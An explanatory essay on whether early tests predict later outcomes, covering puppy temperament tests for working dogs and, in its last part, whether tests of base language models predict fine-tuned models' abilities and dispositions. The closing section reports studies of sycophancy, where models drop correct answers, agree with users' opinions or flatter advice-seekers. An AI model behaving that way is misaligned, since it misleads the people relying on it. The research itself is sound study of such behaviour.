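| Task | At 9 weeks | At about 1.8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Following a pointing hand (50% by chance) | 69% correct | 77% correct |
| Using a block beside the food (50% by chance) | 76% correct | 89% correct |
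| Going round the clear cylinder | 51% correct | 76% correct |
| Looking at the experimenter in the unsolvable task | 1.0 seconds per trial | 3.3 seconds per trial |

Nine-week-old puppies as a group can already use human signals, though *Judgment Bias Responses in Domestic Dog Puppies at 60 Days of Age* notes that researchers still disagree about when this ability becomes reliable. But puppies that scored high were little more likely than others to score high as adults. Across 16 measures, the correlations between puppy and adult scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.18 and averaged 0.06. Even at a correlation of 0.18, a puppy that scores in the top half has only about a 56% chance of scoring in the top half as an adult.

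Three of the 16 correlations were significant: looking at a person who was talking to the dog, going round the clear cylinder, and using the block. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant correlation on average, so a little of what the tests measure probably lasts. The correlations for following a pointing hand and for looking at the experimenter in the unsolvable task were not significant.

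Noisy scores explain some of the weak correlation between puppy and adult results. A puppy that would choose correctly 75% of the time in the long run could easily get anything from seven to 11 right in 12 tries. Based on the spread of scores, the block test's reliability is roughly 0.57 in puppies and 0.64 in adults. Even if the underlying skill were perfectly stable, the observed correlation would be only about 0.6, the square root of 0.57 × 0.64. But the highest correlation for any measure was 0.18, which for a test this noisy implies a true correlation of about 0.3. More tries would raise the observed correlation somewhat, but most of the change between the two ages would remain.

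MacLean and Bray also tried predicting each adult score from all the puppy measures together. For ten of the 16 adult scores, they found no puppy measure worth keeping as a predictor. Puzzle solving was one of the more interesting exceptions. Dogs that solved the puzzles quickly as adults had tended, as puppies, to chase and retrieve a ball keenly and to do worse on a harder version of the cylinder task. Since quick puzzle solvers did better at The Seeing Eye, this might help explain why puppies that retrieve keenly sometimes become successful working dogs. However, MacLean and Bray selected the predictors and measured their strength in the same dogs, so the pattern needs to be checked in other dogs.

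Genes accounted for about 36% of the variation in how well puppies followed a pointing hand, but the puppies that did best had no clear advantage as adults. Breeding for high puppy scores might therefore do little to improve the adult dogs, as reportedly happened at San Rafael.

MacLean and Bray compared puppy scores with adult scores, not with graduation. From a larger series of tests, researchers have so far learned more about development than about which dogs succeed. Vet Candy's *Puppy Geniuses* (2025) describes a five-year project in which Hannah Salomons and her colleagues tested more than 100 retrievers and retriever crosses every two weeks from eight to 20 weeks of age. The puppies were being raised for organisations including Canine Companions and Guiding Eyes. *Longitudinal evidence for the emergence of multiple intelligences* (2026), which appears to be the resulting paper, reports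 that puppies reached adult levels on some tasks within weeks of first managing them, but never reached those levels on others. In some cases, repeated testing changed how the puppies developed. A school that retested its puppies would need to allow for practice before treating rising scores as a good sign.

### Paw preference and brain scans

Some researchers have looked for signs of a dog's suitability in its body or brain. Paw preference is the cheapest of these to measure, and is thought to reflect how the two halves of the brain divide their work. The review by Bray and colleagues lists two studies that linked it to success in guide dogs, but through different measures. In one, of 43 dogs, those with a stronger preference on a test using tape did better. In the other, of 114 dogs, successful dogs tended to use the right paw to hold a food-filled toy and to have a stronger preference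 for one paw when stepping off. MacLean and Hare also measured paw preference in detection dogs, but its relationship with success changed direction between their two groups. Paw preference is also unpromising as a test for puppies, because in MacLean and Bray's study half of the nine-week-olds had a clear preference, compared with 74% of the adults.

Brain scans are far more expensive. Berns, Brooks and colleagues (2017), in *Functional MRI in Awake Dogs Predicts Suitability for Assistance Work*, scanned dogs at Canine Companions that had entered formal training at 17 to 21 months. Functional MRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The dogs first spent two months learning to lie still in a mock scanner with recorded noise. In the real scanner, a person held up one of two hand signals for ten seconds to show whether food was coming. A familiar handler gave the signals in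 half the runs and a stranger in the rest.

Of the 43 dogs with both a scan and an outcome, 33 were placed and ten were released for behaviour. The researchers examined the caudate, which responds to expected rewards, the amygdala, which is involved in arousal, and an area that responds to faces. Dogs whose caudate responded more strongly to the food signal, whoever gave it, were more likely to be placed. Dogs were less likely to be placed if their amygdala and face area both responded strongly when the stranger gave the signals. All the dogs lay still, so a trainer watching them would not have noticed these differences.

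For the comparison with behaviour, trainers scored each dog from 1 to 6 midway through training, mainly on how focused and responsive it was.

| | Always guess "placed" | Sex and trainer's score | Sex and brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released dogs correctly marked | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Placed dogs wrongly marked | 0 of 33 | 9 of 33 | 4 of 33 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 74% | 86% |
| Chance of ranking a random placed dog above a random released one | 50% | 85% | 91% |

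The scan identified no more of the failures than the trainer's score did, but it misclassified five fewer good dogs as failures. These figures come from models fitted and tested on the same dogs. When Berns and colleagues repeatedly held back a quarter of the dogs for testing, the scan's figure fell from 91% to 80%. Because only ten dogs were released, the true figure could plausibly be from about 65% to 95%.

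The study doesn't report the accuracy of the trainer's score on held-back dogs, so the gain from scanning is unknown. The scan-based model had five inputs, compared with two for the model based on the trainer's score. Models with more inputs usually lose more accuracy on new dogs, so the scan-based model's five-dog advantage might shrink or disappear.

Scanning may also be unsuitable for some of the dogs a school most wants to identify. Berns and colleagues chose only dogs that didn't react to recordings of the scanner, which excluded noise-sensitive dogs. The researchers suggest that learning to lie calmly in a noisy machine may have made the dogs better at assistance work. If so, part of the benefit could come from the training rather than the scan.

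More than one study has found that the caudate responds to the food signal. In *Functional MRI in Awake Unrestrained Dogs* (Berns, Brooks and Spivak, 2012), it responded in both of the first two dogs scanned. In *Replicability and Heterogeneity of Awake Unrestrained Canine fMRI Responses* (Berns, Brooks and Spivak, 2013), it responded in eight of 13 dogs, including the original two. The evidence linking this response to placement comes from the 43 assistance dogs. *Two Separate Brain Networks for Predicting Trainability and Tracking Training-Related Plasticity* concerns how trainable working dogs are, which is a different outcome from placement.

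Berns and colleagues estimate that scanning all 43 dogs at $2,000 each would cost $86,000 and that removing the eight correctly marked dogs early would save about $200,000, for a net saving of $114,000. That figure excludes the cost of replacing the four good dogs that the school would lose. If each replacement cost $25,000, the amount Berns and colleagues use for a failed dog, the net saving would fall to $14,000. The school would also have already spent much of the money it hoped to save by the time of the scan, two months into formal training. Berns and colleagues propose starting scanner training at 12 months and scanning at 15 months instead, which would save more if the younger dogs' brain responses predicted placement equally well.

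## Why tests of young puppies predict so little

The table below compares the main groups of dogs in order of age at testing. It gives no base rate where researchers compared puppies' behaviour with their own behaviour as adults, or where the school's summary doesn't include one.

| Study | Age at test | Dogs | Outcome | Base rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide Dogs, UK (2013) | 6–8 weeks | 465 | Qualified as guide dog | 64% | 14 of the 15 lowest scorers failed, but so did 153 others |
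| Guide Dogs for the Blind, California | As puppies | 249 | Became guide or breeding dog | Not given | None of eight subtests predicted success |
| Riemer and colleagues, Vienna | 6–7 weeks | 45 | Adult behaviour | – | One of ten expected links appeared |
| Svobodová and colleagues, Czech police | 7 weeks | 206 | Certified | 72% | Keen players had about an 81% chance, reluctant ones about 60% |
| Wilsson and Sundgren, Sweden | 8 weeks | 630 | Adult test and service work | – | Almost no link |
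| Slabbert and Odendaal, South African police | 8 weeks | 167 | Passed patrol course | 43% | Retrieving score 76% accurate, guessing 57% |
| MacLean and Bray, assistance dogs | 9 weeks | 160 | Same tests as adults | – | Average correlation of 0.06 |
| Lazarowski and colleagues, Auburn | 3 months | 60 | Sold or kept for breeding | 47% | Calm puppies did better, but the overall rating predicted nothing |
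| Zheng and colleagues, Auburn | 3 and 12 months | 180 | Sold or kept for breeding | 64% | 59% accurate at 3 months, 77% at 12 |
| Harvey and colleagues, Guide Dogs, UK | 8 and 12 months | 1,200 | Qualified, or withdrawn for behaviour | 68% | 32 of 42 dogs with red flags were withdrawn |
| Bray and colleagues, assistance dogs | 12 months | 3,569 | Graduated | 40% | 68% accurate, guessing 60% |

Puppies may change after the test, the test may measure them badly, and the outcome may depend on things that no behaviour test could detect. Some of these explanations fit certain groups of dogs much better than others.

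### Fear that has not yet developed

Many puppy tests take place just before puppies become easily frightened. Riemer and colleagues put the rise in fear at about nine or ten weeks, while researchers have traditionally dated its start to eight weeks, according to *Dogs, but Not Wolves, Lose Their Sensitivity Toward Novelty With Age*. Strangers can handle puppies more easily at six or seven weeks, before the fear response has fully developed, according to *Behavior test for seven-week old puppies (Canis familiaris)*. But testing at that age leaves little fear to measure, and fearfulness is a leading reason why guide dogs fail.

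A rise in fear makes early tests poor predictors only if some puppies change more than others, or if nearly all of them score alike beforehand. Riemer and colleagues cite an extreme case, a litter of five captive wolves in which some of the most fearful cubs became the friendliest. The differences between the cubs did not become stable until they were about 12 weeks old.

The most direct evidence comes from Goddard and Beilharz's study of Australian guide dogs. As Riemer and colleagues summarise it, puppies' fear of objects at six or seven weeks did not correlate significantly with their fearfulness as adults. One of three tests of this fear at eight weeks correlated significantly, as did two of four at ten weeks. Fear on a walk, measured from three months onwards, correlated with trainers' later ratings of nervousness, and the correlation more than doubled between three and 12 months.

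Puppies of different breeds also begin to avoid frightening things at different ages. Morrow, Ottobre and colleagues (2015) found this when they tested 98 puppies from three breeds for *Breed-Dependent Differences in the Onset of Fear-Related Avoidance Behavior in Puppies*. A school that tests shepherds and Labradors at the same age may therefore be comparing puppies at different stages of development.

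Some evidence doesn't fit a rise in fear at eight weeks. In *Motivational Factors Underlying Problem Solving*, about seven of 18 dog puppies (38%) showed signs of stress at six weeks and about three (17%) at eight, but they may have been getting used to the tests. A much larger survey of pet dogs, *Active and social life is associated with lower non-social fearfulness*, found that puppies were less likely than young dogs to fear noises and new situations. This supports a rise in fear after puppyhood but doesn't date it to a particular week.

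Dogs change further in adolescence, which Harvey, Craigon and colleagues (2016), in *Social rearing environment influences dog behavioral development*, place at six to nine months in males and six to 16 months in females. At Auburn, males scored higher than females on one measure at three months and on four at 11 months, which Lazarowski and colleagues suggest may be due to sexual development. Batt, Batt and colleagues (2008), in *Factors associated with success in guide dog training*, found that tests at 14 months predicted success better than tests at six months or at the end of training. The second result is hard to explain by development, but the study had only 43 dogs.

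The clearest evidence that predictions improve with age comes from the 180 Auburn dogs, because the same dogs took the test each time. But a test at 12 months is also much closer to the sale, so the dogs have less time to change before the outcome. When Fratkin and colleagues combined many studies, dogs over a year old were no more consistent than younger ones if the two tests were more than 24 weeks apart. Some of the advantage of testing late probably comes from the shorter wait. To separate the effect of age from the effect of the wait, researchers would have to test dogs at different ages and follow them all for the same length of time.

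### Homes, trainers and extra help

Most working puppies move to a new home soon after the test. Harvey and colleagues asked Guide Dogs volunteers about their households and compared the answers with the behaviour of 224 dogs at 12 months. Nine of the 11 household features were related to behaviour. For example, dogs raised with children were more excitable and distractible, and those raised by experienced volunteers were less distractible. But the effects were small. The final models explained 2% to 9% of the variation in each kind of behaviour, and none of the features was clearly related to general anxiety.

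Those figures don't show how much homes matter in total, because 11 questions leave out most of what happens to a puppy in a year. The figures may also overstate the effect of the features the questions cover, because the same volunteers described both the home and the dog. A volunteer with three children, for example, may find any young dog excitable.

Surveys of pets suggest that experience after seven weeks has a larger effect on fear. *Inadequate socialisation, inactivity, and urban living environment are associated with social fearfulness*, which covered 6,000 dogs, found that socialisation between seven and 16 weeks had the strongest association with fear of strangers and other dogs. But owners may take timid puppies out less, so the fear may have come first. *Influence of early life adversity and breed on aggression and fear* reports more fear and aggression in adult dogs that had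 suffered abuse or lost their homes in their first six months, though few puppies in a working-dog programme go through anything so severe.

The three-month scores of the 180 dogs at Auburn predicted nothing useful, even though the dogs all grow up in the same kennels and prisons, so differences between homes are probably not the main reason early tests fail. Those differences better explain the weak results among the Border collies in Vienna, which all became pets.

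A school can also use a test's results to prevent the failures the test predicts. Suppose a test flags 20 puppies as likely to fail, 14 of which would fail if treated like any others, and the school places all 20 with its best volunteers. If this prevents six of the failures, only eight puppies fail. The test's positive predictive value falls from 70% to 40%, even though its scores were just as informative. This may well have happened at Guiding Eyes, where many dogs with poor early scores improved with help.

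Help is a weaker explanation for the British results, because staff did not use the puppy scores when deciding which dogs to withdraw. They could still have helped dogs they saw struggling. Asher and colleagues found that excitable five-month-olds entered formal training sooner than calmer dogs, and suggest that staff may have wanted to give them more support and structure.

### Unreliable scores

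A puppy's test score would vary from day to day even if its temperament stayed the same, and this measurement error weakens the correlation between test and outcome. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities of the test and the outcome measure are 0.6 and 0.7, researchers will observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.32. The test then accounts for about 10% of the variation in outcomes instead of 25%.

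Few researchers have measured how reliable their tests are. Of the 16 papers Brady and colleagues reviewed, only four gave results from testing dogs more than once, and only three reported whether a scorer was consistent. Brady and colleagues asked the papers' authors for more figures but received none. They think the published tests are, if anything, better documented than unpublished ones in use.

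Where agreement between repeated tests has been measured, it is often low. For guide dogs tested at five and eight months, correlations between the two tests were 0.33 to 0.45 for behaviour towards people and 0.39 to 0.46 for play. For hunting and searching in the TSA's dogs, agreement over time was at most 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Because months passed between tests, these figures reflect real changes in the dogs as well as measurement error.

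Scorers can agree about a puppy that would behave differently on another day. Auburn's trainers agreed closely about three-month-old puppies, but they were watching the same performance. If a puppy was sleepy that morning, its sleepiness would have affected both trainers' scores. Lazarowski and colleagues did not use repeated tests to measure reliability, because a dog that has already met a startling object may react differently the next time.

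Unreliable scores can't explain the Swedish result. Wilsson and Sundgren would probably still have detected a correlation of 0.11. The reliability of both the puppy test and the adult measure would have to be as low as about 0.22 to reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to that level, so the true correlation was probably much lower than 0.5.

### Dogs that are too much alike

When a school removes its lowest-scoring puppies, the ones that remain have a narrower range of scores. Small differences in score go with small differences in outcome, while everything else that affects the outcome varies as much as before. If *u* is the standard deviation of the remaining scores divided by the original standard deviation, then

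*r* among remaining dogs = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

If the original correlation is 0.5 and the spread falls to 70%, the correlation among the remaining dogs is about 0.37.

If scores are normally distributed, a school would have to remove the lowest-scoring 30% of puppies to narrow the spread that much. Guiding Eyes releases 15 to 30% of its puppies early, so it may come close, though some of those releases are for medical reasons. Guide Dogs, in Britain, aims to remove only 3%, which would lower a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.47. Early removal could therefore make a test look much less predictive than it is at Guiding Eyes, but it can't explain the weak results in Britain.

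Breeding can also make dogs more alike. Lazarowski and colleagues report that Auburn dropped retrieving from its test because it did not predict success, probably because the dogs there varied too little. Among the South African police puppies, which varied widely, retrieving was one of the best predictors.

An unreliable test is a handicap for a school because staff have to base decisions on its scores. Removing low scorers makes a test look worse than it is to researchers who study only the remaining dogs, but the school may already have benefited from it. If breeding has made all the puppies similar in a particular behaviour, even a perfect test of that behaviour will be of little use.

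Unreliability and early removal can both weaken the same correlation. If errors reduce a correlation from 0.5 to 0.32 and removal then narrows the spread to 70% of its original size, researchers will find a correlation of about 0.23. A puppy in the top half on the test would appear to have a 57% chance of being in the top half on the outcome, compared with 67% at the true correlation of 0.5.

### Outcomes that depend on more than behaviour

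Dogs leave a programme for many reasons. According to the University of Nottingham's *New tool helps pick puppies most suited to guide dog training*, 58% of the 1,401 dogs in the British questionnaire study qualified and 27% were behaviourally unsuited to the work. The other 15% had health problems or became breeding dogs. A researcher who counts every dog that didn't qualify as a failure includes dogs with problems such as bad hips, which a behaviour test can't be expected to predict, and breeding dogs, which are some of the best.

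The behaviour that causes a dog to fail also varies. Fearfulness accounted for roughly half of the failures among the Australian Association's own dogs, so even a perfect test of fear would not have predicted the rest. Brady and colleagues add that a pass-or-fail result hides large differences between the dogs that pass.

The outcome may also depend partly on what people expect of a dog. In the British charity's records of 10,968 dogs, dogs bred elsewhere left about three weeks sooner than dogs the charity had bred itself. Asher and colleagues caution that staff may have expected less of the outside dogs.

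If the people who decide whether a dog qualifies know its test score, the score can influence the outcome it is meant to predict. This contamination usually makes a test look better than it is, so it can't explain weak results, but it may explain some strong ones. In South Africa, the same handlers scored the police dogs from eight weeks to nine months and may have influenced their training. At Guide Dogs, staff made decisions without using the puppy scores or the supervisors' ratings, and both predicted outcomes only weakly. Contamination could explain why prediction was stronger in South Africa, but so could the differences between police work and guide work.

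### Small studies with many measures

In a study of 43 dogs, a correlation has to reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant. Suppose researchers record 20 behaviours, each of which has a true correlation of 0.15 with success. About three will probably be significant, and each of those will look at least twice as strong as it really is. If someone repeats the study with new dogs, those correlations will probably be weaker, even though the links are real.

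*Behavioral and physiological predictors of guide dog success* is a common type of study. It combined three temperament tests with kennel observations and measurements of an antibody in saliva, using between 25 and 113 dogs depending on the measure. Dogs that panted (p = 0.029) or licked (p = 0.005) when another dog distracted them were less likely to succeed. Because the study used so many measures, these results could be due to chance and need checking in other dogs.

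Brady and colleagues found that studies disagreed about whether reactions to noise and other unpleasant things predict success. They suggest this is because researchers used different tests, ages and definitions, and some samples were too small. Part of the disagreement, however, arises because Brady and colleagues misread the Czech result for noise. They recommend that schools pay more attention to confidence and less to fear. That advice is doubtful because their review excluded questionnaires, and fear predicted failure in several large questionnaire studies.

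Testing predictions on new dogs would expose many of these problems. Bray and colleagues did this with the C-BARQ, but the South African and Czech teams did not.

Small samples and untested models make some early results look too good, so later results seem like failures. They don't weaken the real link between puppy test results and adult outcomes.

### Why failure is easier to forecast than success

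To qualify, a dog has to be good enough in every important respect, so a single serious fault can end its career. Suppose guide dogs can fail for five independent reasons, such as fear, distraction, aggression, excitability and poor health, and each reason rules out 10% of dogs. Then 0.9⁵, or 59%, would qualify.

Now suppose a school has a perfect test for one of these hurdles, which identifies the 10% of dogs that will fail it. Of the remaining dogs, 0.9⁴, or 66%, qualify. That is only slightly better than the base rate, so the school still knows little about which of them will qualify.

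The British puppy test produced much the same pattern. Nearly all the dogs below its cut-off failed, but those above it did little better than average. At Canine Companions, the C-BARQ was also better at identifying failures than successes. An anxious dog may also be easily distracted, so real hurdles are not independent, but the same reasoning applies as long as dogs fail for several different reasons.

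### When an early cut pays

Removing a puppy early saves the cost of raising and training it, but some of the removed puppies would have qualified. A hypothetical school spends $5,000 on each puppy up to eight weeks and $25,000 after that, and 60% of its dogs qualify. Each qualified guide dog costs the school $30,000 / 0.6, or $50,000, including the money spent on dogs that fail.

Removing one puppy at eight weeks saves $25,000. If the puppy had a 40% chance of qualifying, the school also loses 0.4 of a guide dog, worth $20,000, so it comes out ahead. If the chance was 55%, it loses $27,500 worth and would have done better to keep the puppy. In general, a cut pays if

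chance that a marked dog would qualify < base rate × (cost still to come / total cost per dog)

At this school, the limit at eight weeks is 0.6 × 25/30, or 50%. By 14 months the school has spent $12,000 on each dog and has $18,000 still to spend, so the limit falls to 36%. The table shows what different cuts would do if the school bred 1,000 puppies.

| Cut | Dogs removed | Of these, would have qualified | Guide dogs produced | Cost per guide dog |
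|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 600 | $50,000 |
| 8 weeks, only the most extreme puppies | 30 | 2 | 598 | $48,900 |
| 8 weeks, fairly weak test | 100 | 40 | 560 | $49,100 |
| 8 weeks, very weak test | 100 | 55 | 545 | $50,500 |
| 14 months, accurate test | 100 | 10 | 590 | $47,800 |

Removing 30 puppies with very poor prospects saves slightly more money per guide dog than removing 100 with middling prospects, and the school loses only two guide dogs instead of 40. The later test saves the most because it leads to far fewer mistakes, even though the school has already spent $12,000 on each dog by then.

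The example probably overstates the savings because it counts the full $30,000 for every dog that fails, though most of those dogs leave before training ends. It also leaves out the cost of the test and assumes that the school can breed more puppies to replace the good ones the test rejects. With the fairly weak test, the school would need about 1,070 puppies to produce 600 guide dogs.

The same rule can be used to compare the real puppy tests. In South Africa, 23% of the puppies with low retrieving scores qualified, against a base rate of 43%, so removing them would pay if more than about 53% of the cost of a dog came after eight weeks. Among the Czech puppies, roughly 55% of the fifth that played least would have passed, against 72% overall, so removing them would pay only if more than about three-quarters of the cost came later. For the 15 lowest scorers in Britain, the threshold is about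 10%. All three thresholds would be higher if the tests predicted less well in new dogs.

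## Whether tests of a base language model predict its fine-tuned versions

Companies that build language models have much the same problem as dog breeders. They spend months producing a base model, then train it further to make the assistant that people use. If tests of the base model could predict how the assistant will behave, a developer could drop poor candidates before paying for the later training. The best of these tests are fairly good at predicting abilities, such as answering questions or fixing software. They seem much worse at predicting dispositions, such as whether a model gives way to a user who is wrong.

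In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Developers save copies of the model during pretraining, called checkpoints, and can test each one. Fine-tuning the finished base model usually takes several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

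### Perplexity and better indicators

Developers often judge a base model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Among models of different sizes, those with lower perplexity usually do better after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether this also holds among models of the same size.

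Researchers made 50 versions of a language model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), varying the training objective, the mix of text sources and how the text was filtered. They then fine-tuned all 50 on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 pairs of models, they checked whether an indicator measured before fine-tuning correctly predicted which model did better afterwards.

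| Indicator | Commonsense reasoning | Answering with retrieved documents | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity at filling gaps in text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on document questions, given five examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Five indicators combined by a trained classifier | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Ordinary perplexity was worse than guessing at predicting which model would do better after fine-tuning. Choosing the model with the higher (worse) perplexity would have been right 62 to 67% of the time. This is probably because some models were trained to predict the next token and others to fill in missing stretches of text, and earlier work had found that training on filling in text helps with fine-tuning. A model trained mostly that way would score poorly on ordinary perplexity but could still do well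 after fine-tuning.

Testing a base model on the later task did not always help predict how well its fine-tuned version would do. When the task was answering from memory, base models' scores on that task predicted which fine-tuned model would be better only 47% of the time, while their scores on document questions did so 70% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues report that their classifier cut the error rate by more than half compared with perplexity. Guessing is a fairer baseline, and against it the classifier cut errors from 50% to about 25%. It was right about 90% of the time on the 20% of pairs that differed most after fine-tuning, but barely beat guessing on the 20% that differed least. The best model was always among its top eight, so a developer could use it to shortlist models but not to choose the best one.

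A related measure, loss, is the logarithm of perplexity. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned nine base models from two families on four companies' data. Loss before fine-tuning explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in loss afterwards, but most of that variation came from differences between the four datasets, and on each dataset the larger models reached lower loss. A more serious problem is that lower loss after fine-tuning went with better work only when the model, data and training method stayed the same, and it did not predict which family of models would do better work.

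### Telling good answers from slightly worse ones

Base models continue text and are poor at following instructions, so a developer can't simply ask one for medical advice and grade the answer. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a base model can recognise a good answer.

The test has 28,683 pairs of answers, covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions and creative writing. For each pair, an AI model wrote one answer that met every item on a list of criteria, then a version of about the same length that broke between one and five of them. A different AI model checked both. The base model was given two worked examples, then the two answers in random order, and had to pick the better one.

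The researchers compared the scores of 16 base models with the fine-tuned versions' scores on ordinary tests in the same fields. The correlations were above 0.9, while scores on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test correlated only weakly with later performance on medical questions.

The 16 models ranged from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, and larger models tended to do better at picking answers. Much of the correlation could therefore come from size, which a developer knows without any test. Size is probably not the whole explanation, since knowledge scores also generally rise with size but were much weaker predictors. But developers often choose between similar models, and a narrower range of scores weakens the correlation, as it does among dogs. If the correlation is 0.91 across all sizes and a developer's candidates have 30% of the full spread in scores, the correlation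 among them would be about 0.55.

Some small models also picked the better answer less than half the time. If unusable responses counted as wrong, the score partly measures whether a model can answer in the format the test requires.

Li and colleagues also tested this more directly by giving three base models the same reinforcement learning on medical questions. The models finished in the predicted order, with a 4-billion-parameter model beating an older 7-billion-parameter one. This is encouraging because ranking by size alone would have reversed those two, but three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

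### Checkpoints that changed places

Developers also test checkpoints during pretraining to decide whether to continue. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes training a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens over three months. The developers scored 23 checkpoints on 22 benchmarks. They then fine-tuned a copy of each checkpoint, as a trial, on about 6 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instructions, and scored the copies on a different set of benchmarks.

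Among 13 earlier checkpoints, the one that ranked first before fine-tuning came third afterward, and the one that had ranked sixth came first. The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 for these 13 checkpoints and 0.44 for the ten later ones. Over one stretch of training, the base scores stayed near 61 while the scores after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8, so a developer who looked only at the base scores might have stopped training too soon.

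The top checkpoints were less than a point apart, and the developers fine-tuned each one only once, so chance could have caused some of the swaps. It probably didn't cause most of them, judging by the published scores. Ranking the checkpoints only by how much pretraining they had received gives a correlation of about 0.96 with the fine-tuned ranking in both groups. Because the fine-tuned results followed the order of training so closely, most of the disagreement probably came from the base benchmarks. The amount of pretraining is a useful baseline for such tests, as the base rate is for tests of dogs, but it can't help a developer choose between two different models or notice a run that is going wrong.

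*No Second Run* also proposes measuring how fast a model learns during fine-tuning. For most models, scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of data:

score = *b* + *k* × log₁₀(*N*/*N*₀)

Here *N* is the amount of fine-tuning data so far, *N*₀ is the amount at the first measurement, *b* is the score at that point, and *k* is the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose model A starts at 50 and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while model B starts at 40 and gains 10. After a hundredfold increase, A scores 58 and B scores 60. An early test would favour A, but a developer with plenty of data should choose B. The case for using improvement as a predictor is stronger here than in the detection-dog studies, because the developer can give both models exactly the same training.

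### Agent skills in base models

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Ordinary agent tests require a model that follows instructions and uses a chat format. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted these tests for base models by presenting the task as a work log to continue. The log opens with three steps from another model's attempt. The base model writes the next thought and command, a program runs the command and adds the output to the log, and the process repeats. If the model repeats itself or tries to submit without changing any code, it gets one hint.

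Six base models solved between 7 and 38% of 500 real software problems on a single attempt. With a second set of agent software, they solved between 4 and 39% and ranked in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.89). The test was also more sensitive to progress than conventional benchmarks were, with the agent score rising by 4.4 points in the last third of one pretraining stage while the conventional average rose by 0.1.

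The format of the log strongly affected the results. On a sample of 100 problems, one model solved 33% when the log mixed ordinary text with simple tags, but only 4% when everything had to be in JSON, a strict data format. A developer who had tried only JSON would have concluded that the model could solve very few of the problems.

The models kept the same ranking after Qin and colleagues gave them all the same light fine-tune. The versions that companies had fully trained themselves were harder to predict. The base versions of MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B scored 38% and 34%, but the finished versions scored 74% and 49%, so a gap of 4 points became 25. With the second set of agent software, Qwen's base model had even scored slightly higher than MiMo's. The finished models were tested in the ordinary agent software, so part of each gain may come from the change of test.

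Many of the gains were in working habits. The base models often had the necessary skill but did not use it consistently. After a failed test, they made a valid new edit about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% for the fine-tuned versions. MiMo explicitly submitted its work in 27% of attempts before fine-tuning and 89% after.

### What a model tends to do

A capability is something a model can do, and a disposition is what it usually does when it could do otherwise. Developers often fine-tune a base model to bring out capabilities it already has and to change its dispositions. Dispositions may well be harder to predict from tests of the base model, therefore, than capabilities.

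Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure it at each stage of training in three open models. The table gives the average for the three models, and a higher figure means more sycophancy.

| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
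| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 93% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging someone who asks for advice | 47% | 78% | 78% |

Sycophancy fell on one test and rose on the other two, so a developer can't use a base model's score to predict even whether sycophancy will rise or fall without knowing how scores on that test usually change. On average, a model's score on a test changed by 23 percentage points between the base and final versions, and by 6 points between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the final version. Three models are too few to show whether the most sycophantic base model becomes the most sycophantic assistant. The base models' scores on the opinion test were also too close to give a useful ranking, at between 71 and 72%.

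A fall in the first row need not mean that a model has become harder to influence. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it:

gap = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the answer the user suggests)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

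The model switches to the user's answer only if the user's claim shifts the log probabilities by at least the original gap between the two answers. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's 10%, a gap of about 2.1 in natural log units. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 98% and 1%, a gap of about 4.6. A shift of 3 toward the user's answer changes the base model's answer but not the fine-tuned model's, although the claim influenced both equally.

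Across 13 checkpoints from five families, Yao and colleagues found that every base model already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source, and ranked the sources in the same order as its fine-tuned versions. This is the best evidence that a disposition can last through fine-tuning. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected. Every fine-tuned version changed its answers more often than its base model when the two were equally certain, so a developer who tested only the base model would have missed this weakness.

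Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, each running from pretraining to a released version. They showed each checkpoint 240 short accounts of moral situations, such as a narrator putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict, then had the user disagree and measured whether the model abandoned it. In most lines, the models already gave way often before fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues' models were defending answers they had chosen, which may be easier to keep than a verdict someone else wrote. That could explain why the two results seem to conflict.

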